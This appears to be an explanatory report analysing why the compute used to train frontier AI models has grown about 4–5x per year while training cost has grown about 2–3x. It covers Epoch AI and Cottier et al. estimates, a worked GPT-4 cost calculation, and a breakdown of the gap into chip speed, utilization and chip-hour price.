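# Why frontier training costs grew more slowly than training compute

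## How fast training compute and training cost have grown

An AI model acquires its abilities during training, when computers run it on many examples and gradually adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Since 2010, developers have increased the computation used to train their largest models by a factor of roughly four to five each year. The cost of a training run has grown by a factor of only two to three a year, so each dollar has bought more computation than it did the year before.

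Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost $2 million in 2023 dollars. It estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $40 million. Computation grew almost 70-fold in under three years while cost grew 20-fold, so a dollar spent on training GPT-4 bought more than three times as many operations as a dollar spent on GPT-3.

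### Training runs, chips and FLOP

The operations are mostly multiplications and additions of numbers with a fractional part. Each one is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, processors that perform many operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples, and says a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. The V100, an older Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.

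Training compute is the number of FLOP in the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers also spend computation on experiments, failed attempts and evaluation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) assumes that the total computation for a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The growth rates for compute and cost both exclude this additional computation.

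Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, describes two main ways to make them. When the design of a model and the size of its training data are known, Epoch counts the operations directly. For the usual kind of language model, the count is about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. Otherwise, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of a chip, and the share of that peak the run achieved, typically 30 to 50%. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for instance, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At an assumed 30% of the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

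Epoch treats its best estimates of a model's training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, to within a factor of about 31. A growth rate fitted to dozens of models is much more reliable than any single estimate, provided the errors do not drift in one direction over time. Epoch also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to training compute as a 32-bit one even though it costs less.

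Growth rates are easier to work with in orders of magnitude (OOMs), because OOMs can be added and subtracted instead of multiplied and divided like growth factors. One OOM is a factor of ten, and the base-10 logarithm of a yearly growth factor gives the growth in OOMs per year. Tenfold growth is 1 OOM a year, 4.2-fold growth is 0.62 and 2.4-fold growth is 0.38.

### Growth of training compute

The most detailed analysis of compute growth is one that Epoch AI made of models released up to May 2024. It distinguishes notable models from frontier models. A notable model is one with a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognised test, historical importance or heavy use. A frontier model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch has since fitted a larger sample of 428 notable models and updated its rate for frontier language models, the kind behind chatbots. Together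 these give the following rates:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 (90%) | 0.61 |
| Notable, larger sample | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2 (90%) | 0.67 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 (90%) | 0.72 |
| Frontier, recent years | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 (90%) | 0.62 |
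| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 (90%) | 0.70 |
| Frontier language models, updated | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 (90%) | 0.70 |

Epoch summarizes the growth in training compute found in its 2024 analysis as "4-5x/year". As a check, its researchers started from GPT-3 and projected forward to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. At 4 times a year, the largest model by then would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 5 times a year, 3 × 10²⁵. They estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵.

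The best row to compare with cost is the growth of 4.2 times a year for frontier models since 2018, because it covers the same kind of model over roughly the same years. It is lower than the 5.3 for the whole period because frontier growth slowed at some point between late 2016 and 2019. Epoch tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly before the slowdown because experiments were small relative to the hardware already available, while runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble. A separate Epoch AI estimate for frontier models since 2018 is almost the same, at 4.17 times a year, with an 80% interval of 3.74 to 4.62.

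The 4.2 figure depends on Epoch's decision to leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their computation to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 to 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.8 to 4.1), because two very large early models make later growth look slower. Epoch considers them untypical of modern machine learning, which seems fair, but warns that the result is sensitive to this decision.

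These estimates have little independent confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, but its chart of training compute uses Epoch's data.

### Growth of training cost

The standard estimate of cost growth comes from Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University. They found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up.

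The paper has two versions. The first, from May 2024, uses 45 models and gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1x per year. The revised version uses 41 models and gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9x per year, which is 0.29 to 0.47 orders of magnitude per year, with a central estimate of 0.38. It excludes fine-tuned versions of models already in the list, which probably explains the smaller sample. The revised version is better for comparison with Epoch's compute growth rates, most of which also have 90% intervals. The less precise figure of "2 to 3x per year" comes from the team's summary for Epoch's website, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024).

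The models in the revised sample date from October 2015 to December 2023. Their costs scatter widely around the trend, and publication date accounts for only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, gives a more recent estimate, with training costs growing 3.5 times a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) dates that rate of growth from 2020.

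### The gap between the two

The gap is the yearly growth factor of training compute divided by the yearly growth factor of training cost. It equals the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar. For frontier models the calculation is:

4.2 ÷ 2.4 = 1.75

In orders of magnitude it becomes a subtraction:

0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 OOM per year

On these figures, a dollar of training cost bought 75% more computation each year, which compounds to about 16 times as much over five years. In that time, compute grows about 1,300-fold and cost about 80-fold. A developer that began with a $10 million run would be paying about $800 million for a run at the end. If cost had risen as fast as compute, that run would have cost about $13 billion.

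FLOP per dollar is a narrower measure than capability per dollar. Better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, by a factor of 2 to 6 each year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That saving is separate from the gap between compute growth and cost growth.

If the errors in the two estimates are independent, a 90% interval for the 1.75 ratio of compute growth to cost growth runs from about 1.35 to 2.3. Pairing the low end of the compute interval with the high end of the cost interval gives 3.6 ÷ 2.9, or 1.24, and the opposite pairing gives 4.9 ÷ 2.0, or 2.45. Compounded over five years, these ratios become factors of about 3 and 88, but both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions.

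Some of the errors should also cancel in the ratio of compute to cost. When Epoch estimates a model's compute from its hardware, it uses the number of chips and the length of the run to calculate both compute and cost. If GPT-4 used half as many chips as Epoch believes, its compute and cost were both about half the published estimates, but its FLOP per dollar was about the same.

The two growth rates also often describe different models and different years. The compute rate of 4.2 starts in 2018 and excludes the AlphaGo systems, while the cost rate of 2.4 starts in 2016 and uses Epoch's cost data, which include them. Replacing the 4.2 with the 3.3 that Epoch found with AlphaGo included narrows the gap to about 1.4, and dividing the low end of the compute interval by the high end of the cost interval eliminates it (2.8 ÷ 2.9). Dividing the 5 for language models by 2.4 errs in the other direction,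 giving about 2.1. The language-model rate covers only the years since 2020, and in its more recent work Epoch AI defines frontier language models as the five largest at release, whereas the cost study used the ten largest models of any kind.

Comparing compute and cost for the same models is a cleaner test. Epoch AI publishes both figures for 59 models, from a Google translation system of 2016 to xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. A trend line fitted to their FLOP per dollar rises about 1.65 times a year. The two AlphaGo systems again have a large influence, because their recorded cost per FLOP is dozens of times that of a typical model from the same year. Without them, the rise is about 1.5 times a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.3 to 1.6. The costs are rounded to a single digit, so the second decimal in these rates means little. Compute still grew faster than cost when both figures come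 from the same models, but the difference is probably somewhat smaller than the headline rates imply. At 1.5 times a year, a dollar buys seven or eight times as much computation after five years, compared with sixteen times at the 1.75 implied by the headline rates.

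## What counts as the cost of a training run

The $40 million that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4 counts only what the final training run used up. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A developer can also rent chips by the hour, and it has to pay for experiments and staff as well as the final run, so there are four reasonable ways to state what a model cost:

| Measure | Question | GPT-4 | Growth per year (90% interval) |
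|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | How much money does it take to buy the hardware? | $800 million | 2.5× (2.1–3.0) |
| Amortized cost | How much hardware value and energy does the final run use up? | $40 million | 2.4× (2.0–2.9) |
| Cloud rental cost | What would it cost to rent the chips for the final run? | about $85 million | 2.5× (2.1–3.1) |
| Full development cost | What does it cost to produce the model, including experiments and research staff? | roughly $140–190 million | no estimate |

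The growth rates and the first two GPT-4 figures come from Cottier and colleagues. The range for full development follows from two of their other results. They put the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million and found that hardware made up 47 to 64% of the full cost of the four models they studied in detail. The rental figure is GPT-4's chip-hours multiplied by a typical hourly price, both given below. A chip-hour is one chip used for one hour.

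Acquisition cost matters most for who can compete, because someone has to raise the money before training starts. The buyer need not be the developer. OpenAI still owned little AI hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and used Microsoft's data centers. Amortized cost better measures what one run uses, because the same chips can later train other models or serve customers. The growth rate of 2.4 times a year, and therefore the gap of 1.75, is based on amortized cost.

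### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues start from the price of a single chip. They collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 types of chip, covering 2015 to 2023. For each GPU, they use the earliest purchase price they found.

Each chip runs in a server that also contains ordinary processors, memory and links to neighboring chips. To find the mark-up for the server, the researchers compared the price of Nvidia's eight-chip DGX servers with that of eight separate chips. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100, three successive Nvidia chips. They applied an average of 1.64 to other chips. Where they had only a server price, they divided it by the number of chips and applied no mark-up.

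The servers also need a network to connect them. In a reference design for Nvidia's H100 chip, the network accounts for about 19% of the cost of the whole cluster. Dividing the server cost by 0.81, or multiplying it by about 1.23, therefore gives the cost of the whole cluster.

Google does not sell its TPUs, so they have no purchase price. For these chips, the researchers made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high estimate from the price of a GPU with equivalent performance, then took the geometric mean. For the TPU v4, the two estimates are about $2,200 and $12,100, and the mean is about $5,200. The estimates for the other TPU versions are also roughly $5,000.

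The next step is to account for depreciation, which happens mainly because newer chips do more work for the same money. Cottier and colleagues set the yearly loss to match how fast machine-learning GPUs had been improving in speed per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year for 32-bit calculations. At that rate, a chip is worth 72% of its original price after one year and half after a little over two.

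The cost estimates leave out hardware failures. The evidence for doing so comes from the training of BLOOM, an openly published language model, on 384 A100 chips, of which one or two failed each week. Even if two failures a week had each destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted about 3.7 years. Nvidia's warranty also covers defects.

The value of a chip when training begins is therefore:

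value at start = price with server and network × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The run then uses up part of that value:

hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is the depreciation rate of 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, which converts it into a fraction of value lost per year. The formula treats the loss as a straight line, although the true curve flattens with time. For a run lasting a full year, it gives a loss of 32% instead of 28%, but most runs are much shorter, so the error is usually smaller. The straight-line formula requires only the total chip-hours, which the researchers could estimate more often than the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

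Energy comes last:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power per chip × average share of that power × facility overhead × electricity price

Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average and TPUs 43%, where rated power includes the chip's share of the server's power. Cooling and power distribution add 10% in the data centers of the largest technology companies and 25% elsewhere.

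### GPT-4 as a worked example

OpenAI has not disclosed what hardware it used to train GPT-4. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial repost of leaked details, reports that about 25,000 A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. The example below uses 95 days. Training ended in August 2022, so it began around May. A100s went on sale in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery, which makes the chips 1.75 years old when training began.

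| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one A100 in 2020 | | $15,000 |
| With its share of the server | × 1.66 | $24,900 |
| With its share of the network | ÷ 0.81 | $30,700 |
| Acquisition cost of the cluster | × 25,000 chips | $770 million |
| Value of one chip at the start of training | $30,700 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | $17,500 |
| Chip-hours | 25,000 × 95 × 24 | 57 million |
| Hardware value used up | $17,500 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | $37 million |
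| Energy | 57 million × 0.81 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | $3 million |
| Amortized cost | | $40 million |

The power figure is based on an eight-chip A100 server rated at 6.5 kilowatts, and the electricity price is roughly the American industrial average. The results match the published figures of $800 million and $40 million after rounding.

In this example, the hardware cost of the run was about one-twentieth of the purchase price, because the chips had already lost 43% of their value by May 2022 and the run used up about 8% of what was left. The ratio varies with the age of the chips and the length of the run. Across the frontier models in the study, acquisition cost is 10 to 100 times the amortized cost.

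Energy is a small part of the amortized cost of a training run. Averaged over the models in the study, chips account for 44% of that cost, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. A large change in electricity prices would therefore have little effect on the cost of a run, although getting enough power to the site may still be difficult.

### Why rental costs more but grows at the same rate

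Cottier and colleagues estimate what a run would have cost in the cloud by multiplying its chip-hours by a rental price for the same type of chip. They take the price from the provider that the developer most likely used, at about the time the developer would have obtained the hardware. They use the price for a three-year commitment, even for short runs. When they asked cloud companies for quotes, they found that prices were negotiable and sometimes far below the public list, and that the three-year price came closest to what a developer would pay.

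The resulting costs are about twice the amortized costs on average, and GPT-4 fits this pattern. In the worked example, hardware and energy cost about $0.70 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, surveyed startups and larger companies and put the baseline price of an A100 in a large cluster at about $1.50 an hour. At that price, 57 million chip-hours cost about $85 million. *GPT-4 Tokens* gives $63 million, on the assumption that OpenAI paid only about $1 an hour.

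A cloud provider's rental prices have to cover chip depreciation, buildings, staff, interest and hours when nobody is renting, plus a profit. Developers that own their hardware avoid paying at least the profit, and those with a special partnership, as OpenAI had with Microsoft, may avoid some of it. The researchers therefore prefer amortized cost for frontier models and expect the rental method to overestimate what most of them cost.

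A constant mark-up does not affect growth, however. If renting always costs twice as much as owning, and the cost to an owner rises by a factor of 2.4, the cost to a renter does too. The measured rates, 2.4 for amortized cost (41 models) and 2.5 for rental cost (36 models), come from slightly different samples and are not significantly different (p = 0.13). Using rental prices gives a gap of 4.2 ÷ 2.5, or about 1.7, almost the same as before.

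That agreement suggests that the prices are sound, since purchase prices and rental prices are separate data. It doesn't confirm the chip-hours, because both methods multiply a price by the same number of them, and an error in that number would make both costs wrong by the same factor.

### Tests of the method

The depreciation rate has little effect on the results, although it looks like the most arbitrary assumption. The evidence on chip improvement supports rates from 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The lower rate reduces the estimated costs by 15% on average, and the higher rate increases them by 10%. Faster depreciation lowers the chips' value when training begins but increases the share of that value the run uses up, so the two effects partly cancel. As an extreme case, Cottier and colleagues tried a rate of 0.3, which corresponds to Nvidia's claim that its chips had become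 1,000 times faster at running AI models in a decade, and the estimated costs rose by 30% on average. The growth rate of costs did not change significantly in any of these tests.

Purchase dates matter even less. If developers received their chips as soon as the chips went on sale and started training slightly later, estimated costs fall by 4%. If they waited 180 days for delivery and started training earlier, the estimates rise by 10%, but neither scenario changes the growth rate.

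The choice of models could matter more. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models by training compute instead of the top 10 gives a similar growth rate. Selecting models by their distance above the long-run compute trend gives a lower rate, but that rule excludes many of the early, cheap models, which artificially flattens the trend line. Excluding models trained on TPUs is the only change that clearly raises the growth rate, to about 3 times a year.

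Individual estimates are far less certain than the trend. Cottier and colleagues simulated the combined effect of errors in all the inputs and found these 90% ranges for the true cost, relative to the estimate:

| Cost | Models trained on GPUs | Models trained on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.2 to 4 times |
| Amortized | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

GPT-4's amortized cost could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. The largest sources of error in such estimates are the chip price, known to within a factor of 2 for GPUs and 4 for TPUs, and the number of chip-hours, known to within a factor of 3.

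Very few developers have published both how much computing they used and what they paid, so cost estimates can be checked against real costs in only two cases. One is BLOOM, whose developers reported that the final run took 1.16 million A100-hours. The project had a €3 million grant for computing, including experiments, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. If it also used 37% of the money, it cost about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues' method gives $0.8 to $0.9 million amortized and $2 million in the cloud, so the $1.2 million estimate lies between the two, closer to the amortized figure.

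The other check is OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained to replicate GPT-3. Meta's training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million is about 25% below that, and the amortized estimate of $0.7 million is 65% below. A round hourly rate like this may well be a rental price, in which case the cloud estimate is the fair comparison.

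Both amortized estimates are below the reported costs, so the method may underestimate costs, though both errors are within the stated range. These checks can't test whether the method measures cost growth accurately, because both models date from 2022 and were trained on A100s. A method that was accurate for them could still be badly wrong for models from 2016.

### When chip-hours come from compute

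There is a more serious problem with using these costs to measure the gap. Many developers do not publish chip-hours. For those models, Cottier and colleagues can estimate chip-hours only by working backwards from training compute, dividing it by the speed that the chips achieved. That speed is the chip's peak multiplied by its utilization, the share of the peak that the run achieved, and when nobody has reported the utilization, the researchers have to assume it:

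chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

Multiplying chip-hours by an hourly cost gives the cost of the run. Dividing training compute by that cost then gives:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600 ÷ cost per chip-hour

When a model's training cost is estimated from its training compute, FLOP per dollar depends only on the type of chip, its cost and the assumed utilization. It would be the same if the run had been ten times as large.

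*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to convert compute into dollars for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It assumes an Nvidia H800 chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a utilization of 15 to 35% for the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, every model gets 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The most pessimistic combination gives 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and the most optimistic 8.3 × 10¹⁷, a more than fourfold difference that comes entirely from the assumptions. These assumptions are adequate for estimating total spending, which is the paper's purpose, but the results can't be used to measure changes in FLOP per dollar.

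Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, so the ratio of compute to cost depends on a hardware utilization rate that OpenAI never confirmed.

Part of the gap between growth in compute and growth in cost depends on what the estimates assume. The part that comes from chips becoming faster relative to their price is based on real data, because peak speeds and prices do not depend on any particular training run. But estimates that assume the same utilization for an early model and a late one cannot show whether developers learned to use their chips better in between.

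The sensitivity tests do not resolve this objection, because they vary depreciation, dates and the selection of models but not the chip-hours. The simulation behind the error ranges does include uncertain utilization, but it measures how wrong a single estimate might be. It would not reveal a steady drift in the errors between 2016 and 2023, which would distort the growth rate.

Acquisition cost partly avoids the uncertainty about utilization, because estimating it requires the number of chips but not how heavily they were used. Across 40 estimates, it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Training runs also became about 1.2 times longer each year, so amortized cost should have grown roughly threefold a year, which would reduce the gap between compute growth and cost growth to 1.4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that amortized cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and they attribute the mismatch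 to the different models in each analysis. That may fully explain it, but the calculation that relies less on guesses about utilization gives a smaller gap.

Models with reported chip-hours would provide the best test, but there are few of them. Meta published the chip-hours or the running time and hardware for both OPT-175B and Llama 3.1-405B, a much larger language model from July 2024. Epoch AI's cost table implies 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for OPT-175B and 7.6 × 10¹⁷ for Llama 3.1-405B. That is a rise of about 10% a year, though the costs are rounded, so it could be anywhere from 2% to 19%. This pair doesn't support a gap as large as 1.75, but single models vary too widely around the trend for one pair to be conclusive, and two years is a short period.

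Epoch's typical range for utilization, 30 to 50%, gives a rough limit on the error. If the estimates assumed a constant 40% while the true figure rose from 30 to 50% over eight years, FLOP per dollar would have grown about 7% a year faster than estimated, and the gap would be 1.87 instead of 1.75. If utilization instead fell from 50 to 30%, the gap would be 1.64. Utilization would need to have changed much more than this for the gap to disappear, though early models may well have fallen outside the typical range.

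### Staff, experiments, buildings and data

Amortized cost leaves out several expenses that a developer pays. This makes the cost estimate too low, but it biases the estimated growth rate only if the missing expenses have grown faster or slower than the included ones.

Research staff are the largest omitted cost for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra). Staff made up 29 to 49% of full development cost with equity included, and 19 to 33% without it. These figures are rough because, for three of the models, the researchers counted the people credited on the paper and assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project, at about $330,000 a year for full-time work. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the hardware cost of the whole development rose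 from $4 million to $90 million. Staff's share of the cost hardly changed, so leaving staff out probably has little effect on the measured growth in cost over that period.

Experiments are harder to leave out of the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes about 2.2 times the compute of its final run. Their evidence includes a remark by OPT-175B's developers that the total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run, and the smaller versions of BLOOM, which used about 63% of that project's compute. The ratio is much higher in more recent figures for whole companies. Denain and Wu found that the final runs of the models OpenAI released accounted for 9.6% of its spending on research and development compute in 2024, so the total was about ten times the cost of those runs. They put the share for final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai in roughly the year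 to mid or late 2025.

Some of that difference comes from definitions, because a company's total includes basic research and unreleased models. But if experiments have really taken a growing share, the full cost of developing a frontier model has grown faster than 2.4 times a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that total compute spending is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times a year at OpenAI. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are only weak evidence about research spending.

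Including experiments adds to both compute and cost, so faster growth in spending on them would not narrow the gap between compute growth and cost growth by the same amount. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If their share has grown, FLOP per dollar has risen more slowly across all of development than for final runs alone.

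Leaving out buildings probably biases estimates of cost growth only a little. The cost of a data center's shell, cooling and electrical equipment depends largely on how much power the data center has to supply, and Cottier and colleagues found that the power capacity needed for frontier training grew by a factor of 2.2 per year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.6). If building costs grew at the same rate, including them would slightly lower the growth rate of total cost.

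There is no comparable figure for training data. Cottier and colleagues call data a potentially significant omission and do not estimate what developers paid for it. If payments for data have grown faster than 2.4 times a year from a substantial base, the total cost of a frontier model has also grown faster than that, without any additional FLOP.

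## Breaking the gap into factors

A training run's compute and its cost are both proportional to its chip-hours, so dividing one by the other removes them. The formula for FLOP per dollar given earlier therefore holds for every run, including those whose developers published their chip-hours:

FLOP per dollar = 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ cost per chip-hour

Larger clusters and longer runs therefore help explain why compute and cost have both risen so fast, but not why compute has risen faster. They can affect the gap only indirectly, for instance if a larger order gets a discount or a larger cluster is harder to use fully.

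The formula also works for yearly growth:

gap = growth in peak speed × growth in utilization ÷ growth in cost per chip-hour

Every cause of the gap has to act through one of these three quantities. Better chips and lower-precision arithmetic raise the peak speed, fuller use of the chips raises utilization, and discounts and in-house chips lower the cost per chip-hour.

### Levels and growth

A factor contributes to the gap only while it is changing. Imagine four developers whose chips reach 100 trillion FLOP/s in year 0 and 400 trillion in year 4. One of them has a utilization of 40% and pays $1 per chip-hour throughout, and each of the others differs from it in one respect:

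| Developer | FLOP per dollar, year 0 | FLOP per dollar, year 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilization, $1 per chip-hour | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.41× |
| Pays half as much in every year | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 11.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.41× |
| Reaches only 20% utilization in every year | 0.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.41× |
| Starts paying half as much in year 2 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 11.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.68× |

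A developer that always pays half price gets twice as much computation for its money, but its FLOP per dollar grows no faster than it would at full price. Similarly, Google's access to its own chips at close to production cost widens the gap only if the saving has grown or those chips have trained a growing share of frontier models.

If a discount that starts in year 2 doubles FLOP per dollar once, it contributes a growth factor of 1.19 a year when averaged over four years, but only 1.09 over eight. The apparent contribution of a one-time improvement therefore depends on the period measured, and a trend line that begins after the improvement doesn't include it.

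### What drove the growth in compute

Epoch AI has estimated how much each component contributed to the growth in training compute. Its sample contains 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest at the time, and excludes fine-tuned versions of other models. It fitted a separate exponential trend to each component:

| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of compute growth |
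|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares compare the logarithms of the growth rates because the components multiply. They change little when the sample includes the 15 largest models instead of the 10 largest. Among the 5 largest, the number of chips has a larger share, 48%.

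More chips and longer runs produced almost three quarters of the growth in compute, and they raised amortized cost along with it. Only faster chips, which account for a little over a quarter of the growth, contributed to the gap between compute growth and cost growth.

Epoch considered utilization as a fourth component but had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Epoch left it out of the main breakdown because the data were poor and the effect was small.

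### Which speed the trend measures

A chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format, so the growth rate of 1.41 depends on which one Epoch AI chose. If a developer disclosed the format, Epoch used the chip's peak speed for it. Otherwise, if the chip could benefit from tensor cores, which are built to multiply matrices, Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers on those cores. For other chips, it assumed ordinary 16-bit arithmetic if the model was published after June 22, 2017 and the chip gained from that format. In all remaining cases, it assumed 32-bit arithmetic.

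The 1.41 includes both hardware improvements and developers' switch to shorter numbers, because both raise a chip's recorded speed. If a developer trained in 8-bit numbers without disclosing it, Epoch's rule would understate the chip's peak speed, and utilization calculated from that speed would be too high by the same factor. Some of the gain from shorter numbers would then be counted as a gain in utilization, but the total would stay the same.

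The estimated growth in chip speed also depends on the starting year. When Epoch began the trend in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. A likely reason is the arrival of tensor cores. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, had a 16-bit peak of 19 trillion FLOP/s, and its successor, the V100, reached 125 trillion, more than six times as much. The A100, from 2020, had a peak 2.5 times the V100's. A trend that starts in 2018 leaves out most of the jump to the V100.

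Chip speed generally rises in steps like these, as each generation replaces the last, but Epoch's trend line is smooth. Epoch also fitted a line made of flat steps and found no significant difference in the average growth rate (p = 0.79).

### A first apportionment

Epoch's breakdown covers compute but not cost. Combining it with the cost growth found by Cottier and colleagues gives a rough split of the gap into factors, although neither study does this calculation and the two cover different models.

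Chip-hours grew by 1.69 × 1.53, or about 2.59 times a year. Amortized cost grew by only 2.4 times a year, so the cost of a chip-hour must have fallen, by a factor of 2.59 ÷ 2.4, or about 1.08 a year. The contributions to the gap of 1.75 are then:

| Factor | Change per year | OOM per year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips, including shorter number formats | 1.41× | 0.149 | 61% |
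| Higher utilization | 1.1× | 0.041 | 17% |
| Cheaper chip-hours | 1.08× | 0.033 | 14% |
| Unexplained | 1.05× | 0.020 | 8% |
| Total | 1.75× | 0.243 | 100% |

The unexplained part arises because the measured components of compute, including utilization, multiply to 4.0 times a year, while compute itself grew by 4.2.

Faster chips are clearly the largest factor, and their growth rate has the narrowest interval. But faster chips usually cost more, and the table records that extra cost under chip-hours, so the 61% is the contribution of speed before accounting for that cost.

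### Missing data

The other rows are much less certain because each growth rate comes from a different set of models. Epoch AI did not know the chip count, chip type and run length for every model. Multiplying the three trends gives growth of 3.65 times a year, below the 4.17 that Epoch measured directly for training compute. Epoch attributes the shortfall to the missing data. When it multiplied the three components for each model that had all of them, and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.27 times a year (80% interval 3.58 to 4.93), which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

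The apportionment attributes part of the shortfall between 3.65 and 4.2 to rising utilization. Among models with complete data, however, chips, speed and run length account for all the growth, leaving no shortfall. Utilization may therefore not have risen at all, which is also the low end of Epoch's interval. At the high end, utilization growth by a factor of 1.2 a year would account for a third of the gap between cost and compute growth.

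The estimate of how much cheaper chip-hours became is even less certain, because it is a small difference between two large and uncertain growth rates. If the errors in those rates are independent, the 80% interval for the factor by which chip-hours got cheaper each year runs from about 0.87 to 1.34. The cost of a chip-hour could therefore have risen by about 15% a year or fallen by about 25%.

Chip-hours may have become more expensive for developers that bought their chips on the market. Cottier and colleagues found that cost grew by a factor of 3.0 a year when they excluded models trained on Google's TPUs. If chip-hours for the remaining models also grew by a factor of 2.59 a year, the cost of a chip-hour rose about 16% a year.

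A separate dataset gives a similar result. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied clusters of AI chips on single sites from 2019 to March 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they started operating:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed of the whole system | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7 |
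| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8 |
| Peak 16-bit speed of each chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1 |

Dividing cost growth by growth in the number of chips shows that the hardware cost per chip rose about 19% a year. Pilz and colleagues had little data on TPUs, so their figure is close to the one expected from the cost trend without TPUs. Both comparisons suggest that the 14% share for cheaper chip-hours depends on Google's in-house chips or on differences between the samples, not on a general fall in chip prices.

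The supercomputer data can also be used to check the whole gap. Peak speed per dollar of hardware grew by 2.5 ÷ 1.9, or 1.32 times a year. If utilization also rose by 1.1 times a year, FLOP per dollar grew by about 1.45 times a year. That is below the headline gap of 1.75 but close to the 1.5 found earlier by comparing compute and cost for the same models. However, the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it includes government machines that companies did not use to train frontier models.

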